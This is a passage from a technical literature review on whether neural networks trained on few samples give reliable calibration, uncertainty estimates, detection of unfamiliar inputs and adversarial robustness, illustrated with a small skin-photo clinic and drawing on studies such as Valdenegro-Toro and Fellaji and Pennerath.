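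The theory is less secure for deep networks than for simple models. No computer can weigh every possible setting of a large network, so practical methods approximate. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows that common approximations may give uncertainty estimates very different from those of the exact Bayesian calculation, and warns that this could cause harm in safety-critical uses. Rosso and colleagues acknowledge that the classical result on how fast uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate does not cover networks with far more parameters than the data can determine. They rely on measured trends instead.

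Conformal prediction avoids both problems because it does not require the network's own uncertainty to be correct. It outputs a set of possible answers and uses separate calibration data to decide how large that set must be to include the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The output might be "mole" for a clear photograph and "mole or melanoma" for a doubtful one. A poor network produces larger sets but can still reach the chosen rate. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) describes a version whose sets widen when training samples are few.

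The standard guarantee assumes that future patients resemble those in the calibration set. It also applies to the average over patients, so the rate could be 90% overall but much lower for melanoma.

Either approach requires someone who can act on the warning. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, object that a self-driving car on a highway cannot switch off its perception when the images are unfamiliar. The clinic can refer a patient to a doctor, but it gains little from the network if it has to refer nearly everyone.

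### The scarce resource is evidence about the finished system

Goldman and Tsotsos approach the problem from engineering standards, which set a maximum failure rate for each use. For road vehicles, they cite a limit of one failure in 100 million hours of driving. Their argument has four premises:

1. A system is safe enough only if its failure rate in use is below the limit.
2. Nobody can test it on every input it might receive, so developers have to estimate the rate from a sample.
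3. They can calculate a trustworthy margin of error only if the sample is random, or if they know how it departs from a random one.
4. Most image test sets are not random samples, and their makers do not know how far they depart from one.

A good score on such a test set therefore does not show that the system is safe enough, however many images the set contains.

The fourth premise comes from the way people build datasets. They choose the classes, decide how many images they want of each, and collect pictures from search engines or with a camera until they have enough. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. When the pictures come from the web, anything that nobody put online cannot be included. Collecting more in the same way preserves the bias, and its size cannot be estimated from the sample alone. The clinic's photographs have the same weakness, because there are 80 of each of the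 seven diseases, which are unlikely to be equally common among its patients.

Goldman and Tsotsos allow for exceptions. If a hospital collects every X-ray it takes in a year, and X-rays change little from one year to the next, it can treat the collection as a random sample of its own X-rays. By the same reasoning, a clinic might learn more about its error rate from a few hundred consecutive patients than from a million photographs on the web, but it could not assume that the result held at another clinic.

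Goldman and Tsotsos draw a stronger conclusion than their mathematics supports. Their calculation allows for the worst possible bias, so it shows that a score on a non-random test set guarantees nothing about a model's true accuracy. They rely on examples of models that did worse on new data to argue that such scores are usually far from the true accuracy, which the calculation does not show. They recommend judging a model by how it reaches its decisions instead of by its accuracy, but they concede that people differ on what counts as a reasonable way to decide.

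Safety engineers put less weight on this conclusion and more on how developers collect and use test data. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), who work on automated driving at Bosch, want developers to list the conditions a car will meet, such as weather, road types and small differences in how the sensors are mounted, and then check that the data cover them. They also warn that test images are often too similar to training images, for example when both come from the same video. Labelled data are expensive, so teams reuse one test set and adjust the network until it passes. The final score then overstates how well the network will do on the road.

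Test drivers would need an impractical number of hours to meet enough rare dangerous situations by chance. If developers add such scenes deliberately, the test set no longer reflects how often they occur, so its average error rate is misleading. Choosing which scenes to add is also hard, because a scene that looks ordinary to an engineer may be difficult for a network. Willers and colleagues therefore recommend targeted tests for known dangers and random field tests for unknown ones.

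Evidence can also accumulate after release. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes updating the estimate of a system's reliability as it operates safely. The initial estimate can rest on as little as one bound on the system's error. The framework is meant to supplement other safety arguments. Developers of a dangerous system would still need enough evidence to justify its first release.

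### Which views are compatible

Pretraining and uncertainty methods can work together, as in *Plex*, but Rosso and colleagues found a possible conflict. When they fine-tuned a pretrained language model, its measured uncertainty stayed flat however many examples they used. They suspect that the fine-tuning data were too small to matter next to the vast pretraining data. If image models behave the same way, pretraining could keep a Bayesian method from reporting high uncertainty when it should, which is when task data are scarce.

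Uncertainty estimates can also be part of the evidence safety engineers want. Willers and colleagues call reliable confidence a "vital enabler" of a safety argument, because a car can respond to low confidence by relying more on other sensors or handing over to the driver. But developers must also test the warning system. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that researchers test detectors of unfamiliar inputs on the same kind of non-random images they use to test classifiers. A conformal guarantee likewise depends on how the clinic chose its calibration set.

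The first two views conflict most sharply. Valdenegro-Toro trained small networks without pretraining, so the results may not apply to a clinic that uses a frozen encoder. Bensaid and colleagues tested their classifier on eleven public datasets, and good results there may not carry over to the clinic either.

Pretraining could still help a clinic whose main concern is evidence that its model works. If 16 photographs of each disease were enough to train a simple classifier, the clinic would use 112 of its 560 photographs for training and have 448 left for calibration and testing. Training from scratch would require more photographs and leave fewer to check the result.

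### The disputed questions

1. Do calibration, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and robustness get worse with few training samples? If they change little, the size of the benchmark is a weak reason to distrust its results.
2. Does a model trained on little data report more uncertainty? The Bayesian case for accepting a small dataset depends on this.
3. Do methods chosen on large benchmarks work on small and practical datasets? Reliability could fall for every method while their order stayed the same, in which case the published rankings would still be useful.
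4. Does pretraining make models with few labels reliable? High accuracy does not settle this, especially for images unlike those used in pretraining.
5. What does conformal prediction guarantee with a small calibration set? The clinic needs to know how far the actual coverage may fall below the chosen rate.
6. How much evidence of safety does a small test set give? Even a random sample may be too small to show that serious errors are rare enough.

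## Do calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs and robustness get worse with few training samples?

The warning that benchmark results may not carry over to small datasets is based largely on an experiment by Valdenegro-Toro, who trained the same small network on sets of ten to 50,000 images. In most other experiments, calibration was also worse after training on few images, though some showed no steady trend. How a small training set affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs depends on how the detector works. Valdenegro-Toro did not test robustness to small deliberate changes to the input, but there is a proof that this robustness can require many more samples than ordinary accuracy does.

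### From ten training images to 50,000

Valdenegro-Toro drew random training sets from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR10 with 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images per class. Each size had five trials, each with a new draw and a newly trained network. At the largest size, the CIFAR10 draws included every training image, so those five trials differed only through randomness in training.

The network had three convolutional layers, which respond to small patterns anywhere in the image, and two further layers that turn the patterns into a score for each class. Valdenegro-Toro used this plain network as a baseline and compared it with six uncertainty methods built on the same design. Two of them were Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. Another, DropConnect, resembles dropout but switches off random connections between units rather than the units themselves. The other three work differently:

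- Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) is the method that measures uncertainty by an image's distance from the centre of each class. The network converts the image into a list of numbers and chooses the class whose centre is nearest.
- Flipout belongs to a family of Bayesian methods that replace each fixed parameter with a bell curve of possible values. Every prediction draws new values from the curves, and Valdenegro-Toro averaged 50 such predictions per image. Flipout itself is a way of varying the random draws within a batch of training images, which makes training more stable.
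- Gradient uncertainty treats the network's own answer as if it were the correct label and calculates how strongly further training on it would change the parameters. A large value means low confidence.

The unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST for the networks trained on Fashion MNIST, and house numbers from the SVHN dataset for those trained on CIFAR10.

All the methods were well calibrated on their own training images at every training-set size, except gradient uncertainty with fewer than 250 images per class. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a network that has memorised ten images and is nearly certain about each is almost perfectly calibrated on them. On test images, calibration was poor with few training samples and improved as the training set grew. The deep ensemble and Flipout had the best calibration overall.

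For unfamiliar inputs, Valdenegro-Toro calculated the AUROC for three pairs of image sets.

| Images compared | AUROC with few training samples | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar test images and unfamiliar images | lower | rises for all the uncertainty methods |
| Training images and unfamiliar images | high | falls for most methods, stays almost constant for the ensemble, rises for DUQ and gradient uncertainty |
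| Training images and familiar test images | high | falls steadily |

Only the comparison in the top row matches practical use, where every input is new to the network, but the other two help explain it. After training on a few images, a network gives those images much higher confidence scores than anything else, so the scores separate them from both house numbers and new pictures of ships. The network has not learned what ships have in common, so its scores don't separate new ships from house numbers well. With more training images, the scores for new ships get closer to those for the training ships, and the AUROC between training and test images should settle near 0.5.

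No method was best throughout. The ensemble did well on accuracy and calibration but less well at separating test images from unfamiliar ones. DUQ had the lowest confidence when samples were few, which is appropriate, but its calibration was erratic below 50 images per class. Gradient uncertainty had the worst calibration and was poor at detecting unfamiliar images. Detection results changed considerably depending on whether the detector used the largest class probability or the entropy of all ten class probabilities.

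### Why few samples make a network overconfident

The ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but the way networks learn suggests that those trained on few samples will usually be too confident.

The usual loss for a single training image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the highest-scoring class is correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the scores cuts it to 0.14, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.02, without changing the predicted class. Larger scores therefore produce the rising confidence that Guo and colleagues described in networks that already fit their training images. They also raise confidence on new images, including those the network gets wrong.

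Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, explain why this does more harm when the training set is small. With long enough training, confidence approaches 100% regardless of the number of training images, but accuracy on new images depends heavily on that number. Suppose two networks average 99% confidence. If the one trained on many images is right 95% of the time, it is overconfident by four percentage points, while the one trained on few images is overconfident by 44 points if it is right 55% of the time.

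They also prove a version of this for simple linear classifiers. They construct a data distribution with some features so rare that a small sample is likely to miss them, and compare training sets of $n$ and $30n$ examples. If training can make the scores large enough, both classifiers report confidence arbitrarily close to 100% on every possible input. With high probability, the classifier trained on the larger set makes no errors, while the other has an error rate of at least $1/(20n)$. For $n = 100$, that minimum is one error in 2,000 inputs, so the theorem shows that the effect exists but not that it is large.

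It was large in their experiments. They removed 90% of the training images from half the classes of CIFAR100, leaving about 50 images in each of those classes, and trained one network on the reduced dataset.

| CIFAR100 classes | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to about 50 training images each | 39.6% | 72.8% | 33.2 points |
| Left at full size | 84.1% | 90.9% | 6.8 points |

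The network was less confident about the reduced classes, but its accuracy on them fell much further, so it became more overconfident. Competition from classes with ten times as many examples probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. But overconfidence also increased when Zhao and colleagues shrank all the classes equally.

### Limits of the experiment

Valdenegro-Toro lists ImageNet as a standard benchmark but does not use it. Both datasets in the experiment contain tiny images in ten classes, while photographs from a clinic are larger and often harder to tell apart.

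The experiment used the same training settings at every dataset size. Each network made 100 passes through its training set in batches of up to 64 images. That meant 100 parameter updates with ten images and about 78,000 with 50,000 images. Settings chosen separately for each size might have given better calibration on the small sets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having few samples from the effect of unsuitable settings.

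Valdenegro-Toro also changed some of the methods from their usual form, replacing DUQ's way of finding the class centres, applying Flipout only to the last layer and removing Flipout's prior. The prior has the most influence when data are scarce, so the Flipout results are weak evidence about Bayesian methods in general. Gradient uncertainty does not produce a probability, so Valdenegro-Toro rescaled its values to lie between 0 and 1 and subtracted them from 1. This conversion may partly explain the poor calibration.

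A random subset of CIFAR10 also keeps the benchmark's clean labels, which matters because wrong labels make a network underconfident, the opposite of the effect of few samples. When Zhao and colleagues gave random labels to 30% of the training images in half the CIFAR100 classes, the network's average confidence on test images from those classes was 62.7%, while its accuracy was 68.9%. A network trained on a real dataset that is small and badly labelled could therefore be either overconfident or underconfident.

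### Calibration in other experiments

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained networks on subsets of ImageNet and CIFAR10, in one case with only about 2.3 images per class. They chose the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, separately for each network and training set size, and gave every network the same number of adjustments. The networks still became overconfident. As training went on, the error rate on new images levelled off but the loss kept rising, because the networks were making about the same mistakes with increasing confidence.

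They also kept 10% of the available images out of training and used them for temperature scaling. The loss on new images then remained stable over a wide range of training-set sizes. Temperature scaling therefore seems to largely correct the overconfidence caused by small training sets, at least on average. The clinic with 560 skin photographs would need to set aside 56 of them, or eight for each disease. The loss depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the result does not show how much calibration error was left.

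A single temperature can also hide problems in rare classes. Zhao and colleagues cut half the CIFAR100 classes to 5% of their training images, then applied one temperature to the whole network. This improved calibration for the large classes but worsened it for the small ones. Choosing a separate temperature for each predicted class improved both. However, they had 5,000 images for choosing the temperatures, and someone with a small dataset would have to estimate each temperature from a handful.

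Studies that use artificial data can measure calibration more precisely because the researchers know the correct probabilities. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate image generator for each class of animal photographs. The generators produced labelled pictures and gave the exact probability that a picture belonged to each class. Calibration error fell as the number of training pictures rose from 100 to 10,000. The networks' probabilities also moved closer to the correct ones, though some networks improved much more than others. On a measure where zero is perfect, ResNet-18, a standard image network, improved from 0.160 with 100 pictures to 0.026 with 40,000. A vision transformer, a newer design that usually depends on pretraining, improved only from 0.131 to 0.117.

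MobileNet, a compact network, was an exception in their second test, which used up to 45,000 generated pictures of ImageNet classes. Its calibration error rose sharply between about 2,000 and 10,000 pictures before falling again. Khorasani and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted the smallest sets and had to change its internal representation when it received more data. A project that collected more data within this range could temporarily make its model's calibration worse.

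*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods on an even simpler artificial problem, sorting points on a plane into two classes, with training sets of 250 to 10,000 points. Calibration was reasonable at all sizes and generally improved with more data, but it was often poor at the edges of the data, where training points were sparse. Few test points fell in these regions, so they had little effect on the overall score.

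Studies in engineering and physics mostly also find that calibration is worse with less training data. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) reports that larger training sets lowered both the error rate and the expected calibration error (ECE) of neural network ensembles on three datasets. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) tested networks that predicted forces and energies in simulations of atoms. With a smaller and less complete training set, calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for the deep ensemble and from 0.13 to 0.27 for one Bayesian network, but stayed about the same for another (0.06 with the larger set and 0.05 with the smaller).

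In other results, calibration does not improve steadily as the training set grows. *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that stand in for physical simulations. With Monte Carlo dropout, the calibration error fell from 0.125 with 20 training examples to 0.038 with 40, then rose to 0.067 with 70.

The clearest counterexample comes from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned a text model on varying shares of a dataset. The ECE was 9.6% with 10% of the data and 4.1% with 20%. The model was overconfident by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it. The differences between sizes were about as large as those between repeated runs at the same size, so they may be due to chance. Unlike Valdenegro-Toro, the researchers adjusted the model's confidence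 at each size, using as few as 14 held-back examples.

Network size probably matters as well. *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty* (2022) tested small networks on 20 public tabular datasets, several with fewer than 1,000 rows, and found no drastic effect from the small samples. The paper attributes this partly to the networks' small number of parameters. A network that cannot fit all its training examples has less opportunity to keep raising its confidence, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' explanation.

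### Unfamiliar inputs in other experiments

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) come closest to repeating Valdenegro-Toro's detection test. They took 500, 1,000 or 5,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, using 80% for training and the rest for validation. They trained an ordinary network and a Bayesian one and compared several measures of how unfamiliar an image was, including the entropy of the class probabilities and the distance between the network's scores for a new image and its scores for the most similar training images.

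| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, entropy | Ordinary network, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.52, 0.68, 0.79 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.94 | 0.77, 0.74, 0.89 |
| Japanese characters | 0.66, 0.73, 0.84 | 0.75, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.89 |
| Printed letters | 0.54, 0.66, 0.82 | 0.86, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 |
| Characters from 50 alphabets | 0.15, 0.86, 0.72 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00, 0.99 |

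Each cell gives the AUROC for 500, 1,000 and 5,000 training images. With 500 images, the ordinary network's entropy was almost useless for telling clothing from digits. It was much worse than guessing on the characters from 50 alphabets, because entropy was usually lower for those characters than for digits. The AUROC generally rose with more training images, as Valdenegro-Toro had found.

The distance score was much less sensitive to training set size. With 500 images, it already reached 0.90 for printed letters, while entropy from the same ordinary network reached only 0.54. A network's scores can therefore contain useful information about unfamiliarity that is lost when they are converted to probabilities. A project with few samples may gain more from changing the detector than from collecting a few hundred extra images.

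The Bayesian network's advantage is harder to interpret. It may have detected unfamiliar images better partly because it was a better classifier. With 500 images, it classified 92.6% of the digits correctly, against 84.2% for the ordinary network. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) reports a similar link for brain signals. Models that were better at recognising imagined movements were generally also better at detecting unfamiliar signals, although DUQ was one of two exceptions.

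More accurate networks are not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design but were trained on ImageNet in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy up to a point, then declined when advanced training methods raised accuracy further. No detector was best on all the networks, even though ImageNet has more than a million images, so Valdenegro-Toro's failure to find a winner is not peculiar to small training sets.

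Many detectors also have to learn from examples of familiar images, but they may need far fewer than the classifier does. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector for networks already trained on ImageNet. Fitting it on 1% of the training images, roughly 7 to 13 per class, gave an average AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.886 on all of them. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) present another detector in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*. It is not very sensitive to the number of samples, but they say that many competing methods are. Both tests rely on a good network, which someone training from scratch on a few hundred images does not have.

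A detector that learns what normal images look like from scratch can need thousands of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), researchers trained image generators on pictures of healthy blood cells and used the generators to recognise abnormal cells. Generators trained on fewer than 10,000 of these pictures did worse than one trained on about 90,000 pictures of a different kind of tissue.

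More data may also fail to help with inputs that are very different from the training set. Grefsrud and colleagues tested their methods on points far outside the training data. Most of the deep learning methods assigned almost no uncertainty to these points, whether they were trained on 250 points or 10,000. Two statistical methods that do not use neural networks assigned more uncertainty to them.

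### Robustness can require more samples than accuracy

An attacker can often make a network give the wrong answer by changing every pixel so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to resist such changes can take many more training samples than learning to classify unaltered inputs.

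Their main example has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, which one can think of as pixels:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the typical pattern of the positive class, with entries of about size 1, and the negative class has the opposite pattern. The entries of $z$ are independent random noise, and the noise level $\sigma$ can be as high as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ pixels, $d^{1/4}$ is 10, so the noise in each pixel can be several times larger than the signal. A single pixel then gives almost no information about the class, but thousands of pixels together give enough to classify accurately. With high probability, a classifier that compares new inputs with one labelled example will be wrong at most 1% of the time.

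Now suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, and the sign of the total is its answer. The attacker does the most damage by shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that counts against the correct answer, which changes the total by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights come from one noisy example, they are mostly noise, and the attacker can exploit all of it. Averaging $n$ labelled examples reduces the noise in the weights from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack stops working when $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is small enough, which requires $n$ to be at least proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. At the highest noise level, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, so the number of examples needed is

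$$n \approx C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for some constant $C$. One example is still enough if $\varepsilon$ is very small, below about $d^{-1/4}/4$. For larger changes, the requirement grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the square root of that is about 55. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the square root is about 388. These are not numbers of training images, because the constant is unknown, but they imply that the larger picture needs about seven times as many.

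Schmidt and colleagues prove that better algorithms cannot avoid this. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning method will be wrong on about half of the attacked inputs, which is no better than guessing. With so few examples, the best estimate of the pattern $\theta^*$ has only small entries, so the attacker can subtract it from positive inputs and add it to negative ones without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the training examples. The attacker makes the same change to every input in a class and does not need to know which classifier is in use.

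But the result depends on the kind of data. In a second example, every pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$, and one labelled example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. A classifier can remove any change smaller than 1 by rounding each pixel to the nearer value, so one example is enough for robustness too. Images in MNIST are almost black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images needed for a robust network. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR10.

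They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, using attacked images so that the networks would learn to resist them. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack required many more training images than reaching it on unaltered images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off while accuracy under attack was still rising. With all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, a network learned to classify those images correctly even under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one, which was the best published result at the time.

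Later theoretical work has reached similar conclusions in other ways. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) connect the theorem with geometric studies, which start from evidence that real images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. According to the notes, robustness also requires many parameters, and a network needs more of them to make its output less sensitive to changes in the input. A clinic might choose a small network to limit overconfidence, but that network could be easier to fool.

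## Does a model trained on little data report more uncertainty?

The Bayesian case for accepting a small dataset depends on the network reporting more uncertainty when it is trained on fewer examples, as it should in theory. But an ensemble trained on a few hundred images can report less uncertainty than one trained on a thousand, and its uncertainty may not separate right answers from wrong ones. Most studies that found the expected pattern in image networks used much larger training sets.

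Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble doesn't reflect errors they all share, so at any training-set size the reported uncertainty may be low even when the actual error is large.

### Measuring disagreement

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both give several predictions for one image. If $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(K)}$ are the class probabilities from $K$ networks, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is

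$$H\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p^{(k)}\Bigr) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H\bigl(p^{(k)}\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the separate predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty due to disagreement between the predictions. This difference is called mutual information because it is the amount that knowing the right parameters would tell us about the label.

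| Predictions of two networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

When both networks predict (0.9, 0.1), the epistemic uncertainty is zero even if the true class is the one to which they give 10%. It is also zero when both predict (0.5, 0.5). Two networks that have learned nothing could predict (0.5, 0.5) for every image, and the formula would attribute all their uncertainty to ambiguous images rather than to a lack of training. A user would still see a warning in the total uncertainty, but not in the disagreement alone.

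### Why uncertainty should fall as data grow

The theory is simplest for linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features of the input. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the result for a Bayesian version with $P$ uncorrelated features and $N$ training examples:

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = \frac{P}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2}$$

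Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of each weight under the prior. If both equal 1 and there are 20 features, the uncertainty is 20 before training, 0.198 after 100 examples and 0.0995 after 200. Once the data outweigh the prior, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so doubling the number of examples halves it.

The same rate holds for classification under stricter conditions. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a general version of the following approximation for two classes:

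$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} \approx \frac{V}{2p(1-p)}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the true probability of one class, and $V$, the variance of the model's estimate of $p$, shrinks as $1/N$. For the same variance, the epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, is larger for an easy image than for an ambiguous one. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, $V$ is 0.01, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.056 nats for an image with a true probability of 90% but 0.02 nats for one with a true probability of 50%.

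The proof assumes that exactly one setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, and that the range of plausible settings narrows to a bell curve around it. Neither assumption holds for a neural network. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can identify a single setting. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, and the clinic's 560 photographs would leave most combinations of them undetermined. Rosso and colleagues did recover the $1/N$ trend when they replaced a small network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, which suggests that the network's non-linearity causes the departure from that trend.

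Even when the rate does not hold, epistemic uncertainty cannot rise on average as examples arrive, provided that the model follows Bayes' rule exactly, as Fellaji and colleagues prove. The expected drop equals the information that the new label provides about the test label, which is never negative. The result holds for networks of any size.

Individual examples can still raise uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and 5% to the hypothesis that it lands heads one time in ten. Its epistemic uncertainty about the next toss is 0.080 nats. Seeing a head lowers this to 0.010. Seeing a tail raises it to 0.327, because the unlikely hypothesis becomes much more credible. Under the model, the probability of a head is 86%, so the average uncertainty after one toss is 0.054 nats, lower than the initial 0.080.

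That average uses the model's own expectations. If the coin actually lands tails nine times in ten, uncertainty will usually rise on the first toss, even though the model calculates everything correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) warns that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the model of the data are appropriate. A clinic would have to choose a prior for millions of network parameters, none of which has a meaning a doctor could judge.

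Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, forecast the output of wind turbines. Because the output is a number, they measured disagreement by the variance of the networks' forecasts. This variance changed with the size of the training set as the theory predicts. They also cite a comparison of 19 methods, nearly all of which gave estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty that rose and fell together, with rank correlations of at least 0.78. So in practice the subtraction may not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

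### Low uncertainty on small training sets

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) give the clearest evidence that models trained on less data don't always report more uncertainty. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR10 and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed on the test images. With more than about 1,000 training images, disagreement fell as the training set grew. Below that size, it rose as the training set grew, so the ensembles trained on the least data reported less uncertainty than those trained on somewhat more.

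They also compared disagreement on the images that each ensemble classified correctly with disagreement on those it misclassified. Disagreement was clearly higher for the misclassified images in ensembles trained on large sets, but in those trained on small sets it was similar for both groups and varied little within either. This is a more serious problem for the clinic than the low average disagreement. A doctor could correct for uncertainty that was uniformly too low by referring more patients, but no threshold can separate the mistakes from the correct classifications if both have similar scores.

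Next, Fellaji and Pennerath varied the size of both the network and the training set. They switched to plain networks with two hidden layers, whose size is easy to change, and tested both ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected. On CIFAR10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. They call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because larger networks were generally more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same data.

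The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers used disagreement to tell house numbers from CIFAR10 test images, large networks trained on little data did worse than chance (AUROC below 0.5), because they disagreed more about new pictures of familiar objects than about house numbers. Large networks trained on plenty of data detected the house numbers well. But small networks trained on plenty of data also did worse than chance, which the hole does not explain. Valdenegro-Toro, too, found poorer detection after training on few images.

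In the follow-up study, Fellaji and colleagues counted how often uncertainty fell when they went from one training set to the next larger one. Each set contained all the images in the smaller ones, and the CIFAR10 sets ranged from about 200 images to the full training data. For CIFAR10 and SVHN, a pretrained network first converted the images into lists of features.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
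|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |

On CIFAR10, the deep ensemble's uncertainty did not fall in more than half the steps. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every class, made Monte Carlo dropout worse on all three datasets. The smoothing pushes the predictions towards an even spread over the classes, so they agree more.

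Fellaji and colleagues conclude that only a poor approximation to the exact Bayesian calculation can cause the failures. But as the coin example shows, their theorem does not rule out a bad prior as a cause. They themselves trace the hole mainly to the prior, or to the part of the training loss that takes its place.

### Possible causes of the hole

The conflictual ensemble is meant to fill the hole by changing the training loss. It has one network per class, and each network is trained as if every 20 real examples came with one extra example of that network's class. With ten classes and no data, each network would favour a different class, so they would disagree strongly. As real examples accumulate, they should outweigh these preferences.

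The method raised the average uncertainty on CIFAR10 from 0.102 to 0.507 nats without lowering accuracy. It also improved the detection of unfamiliar images, raising the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.74. But it was no better at telling wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 on CIFAR10, against 0.75 for the ordinary ensemble, and 0.78 against 0.83 on SVHN. These figures are averages over all sizes of network and training set, so they may hide a benefit on small sets. Still, they show that an ensemble can report more uncertainty when data are scarce without being more useful to a doctor choosing which cases to review.

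Too little training could also produce the hole, which would make it partly a result of the training settings. Fellaji and Pennerath trained their plain networks for 100 passes through the training set on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR10, so networks with smaller training sets got fewer parameter updates. Networks whose parameters had barely changed might give all classes similar probabilities and therefore agree with each other. Longer training on the same images would raise their confidence towards 100%, and networks that were confident in different answers would disagree strongly.

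In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) proposes that large networks have low uncertainty because a wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones. Two such averages disagree less than two single networks do, even without more training data.

To show the effect directly, Kirsch took 24 networks trained on CIFAR10 and grouped them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. Although the networks themselves stayed the same, the groups' average predictions on house numbers disagreed less as the groups grew, and detection of the house numbers slowly worsened. In a simpler test with only four training points, enlarging the groups from one network to 64 made the uncertainty between those points almost vanish, even though there was no data there.

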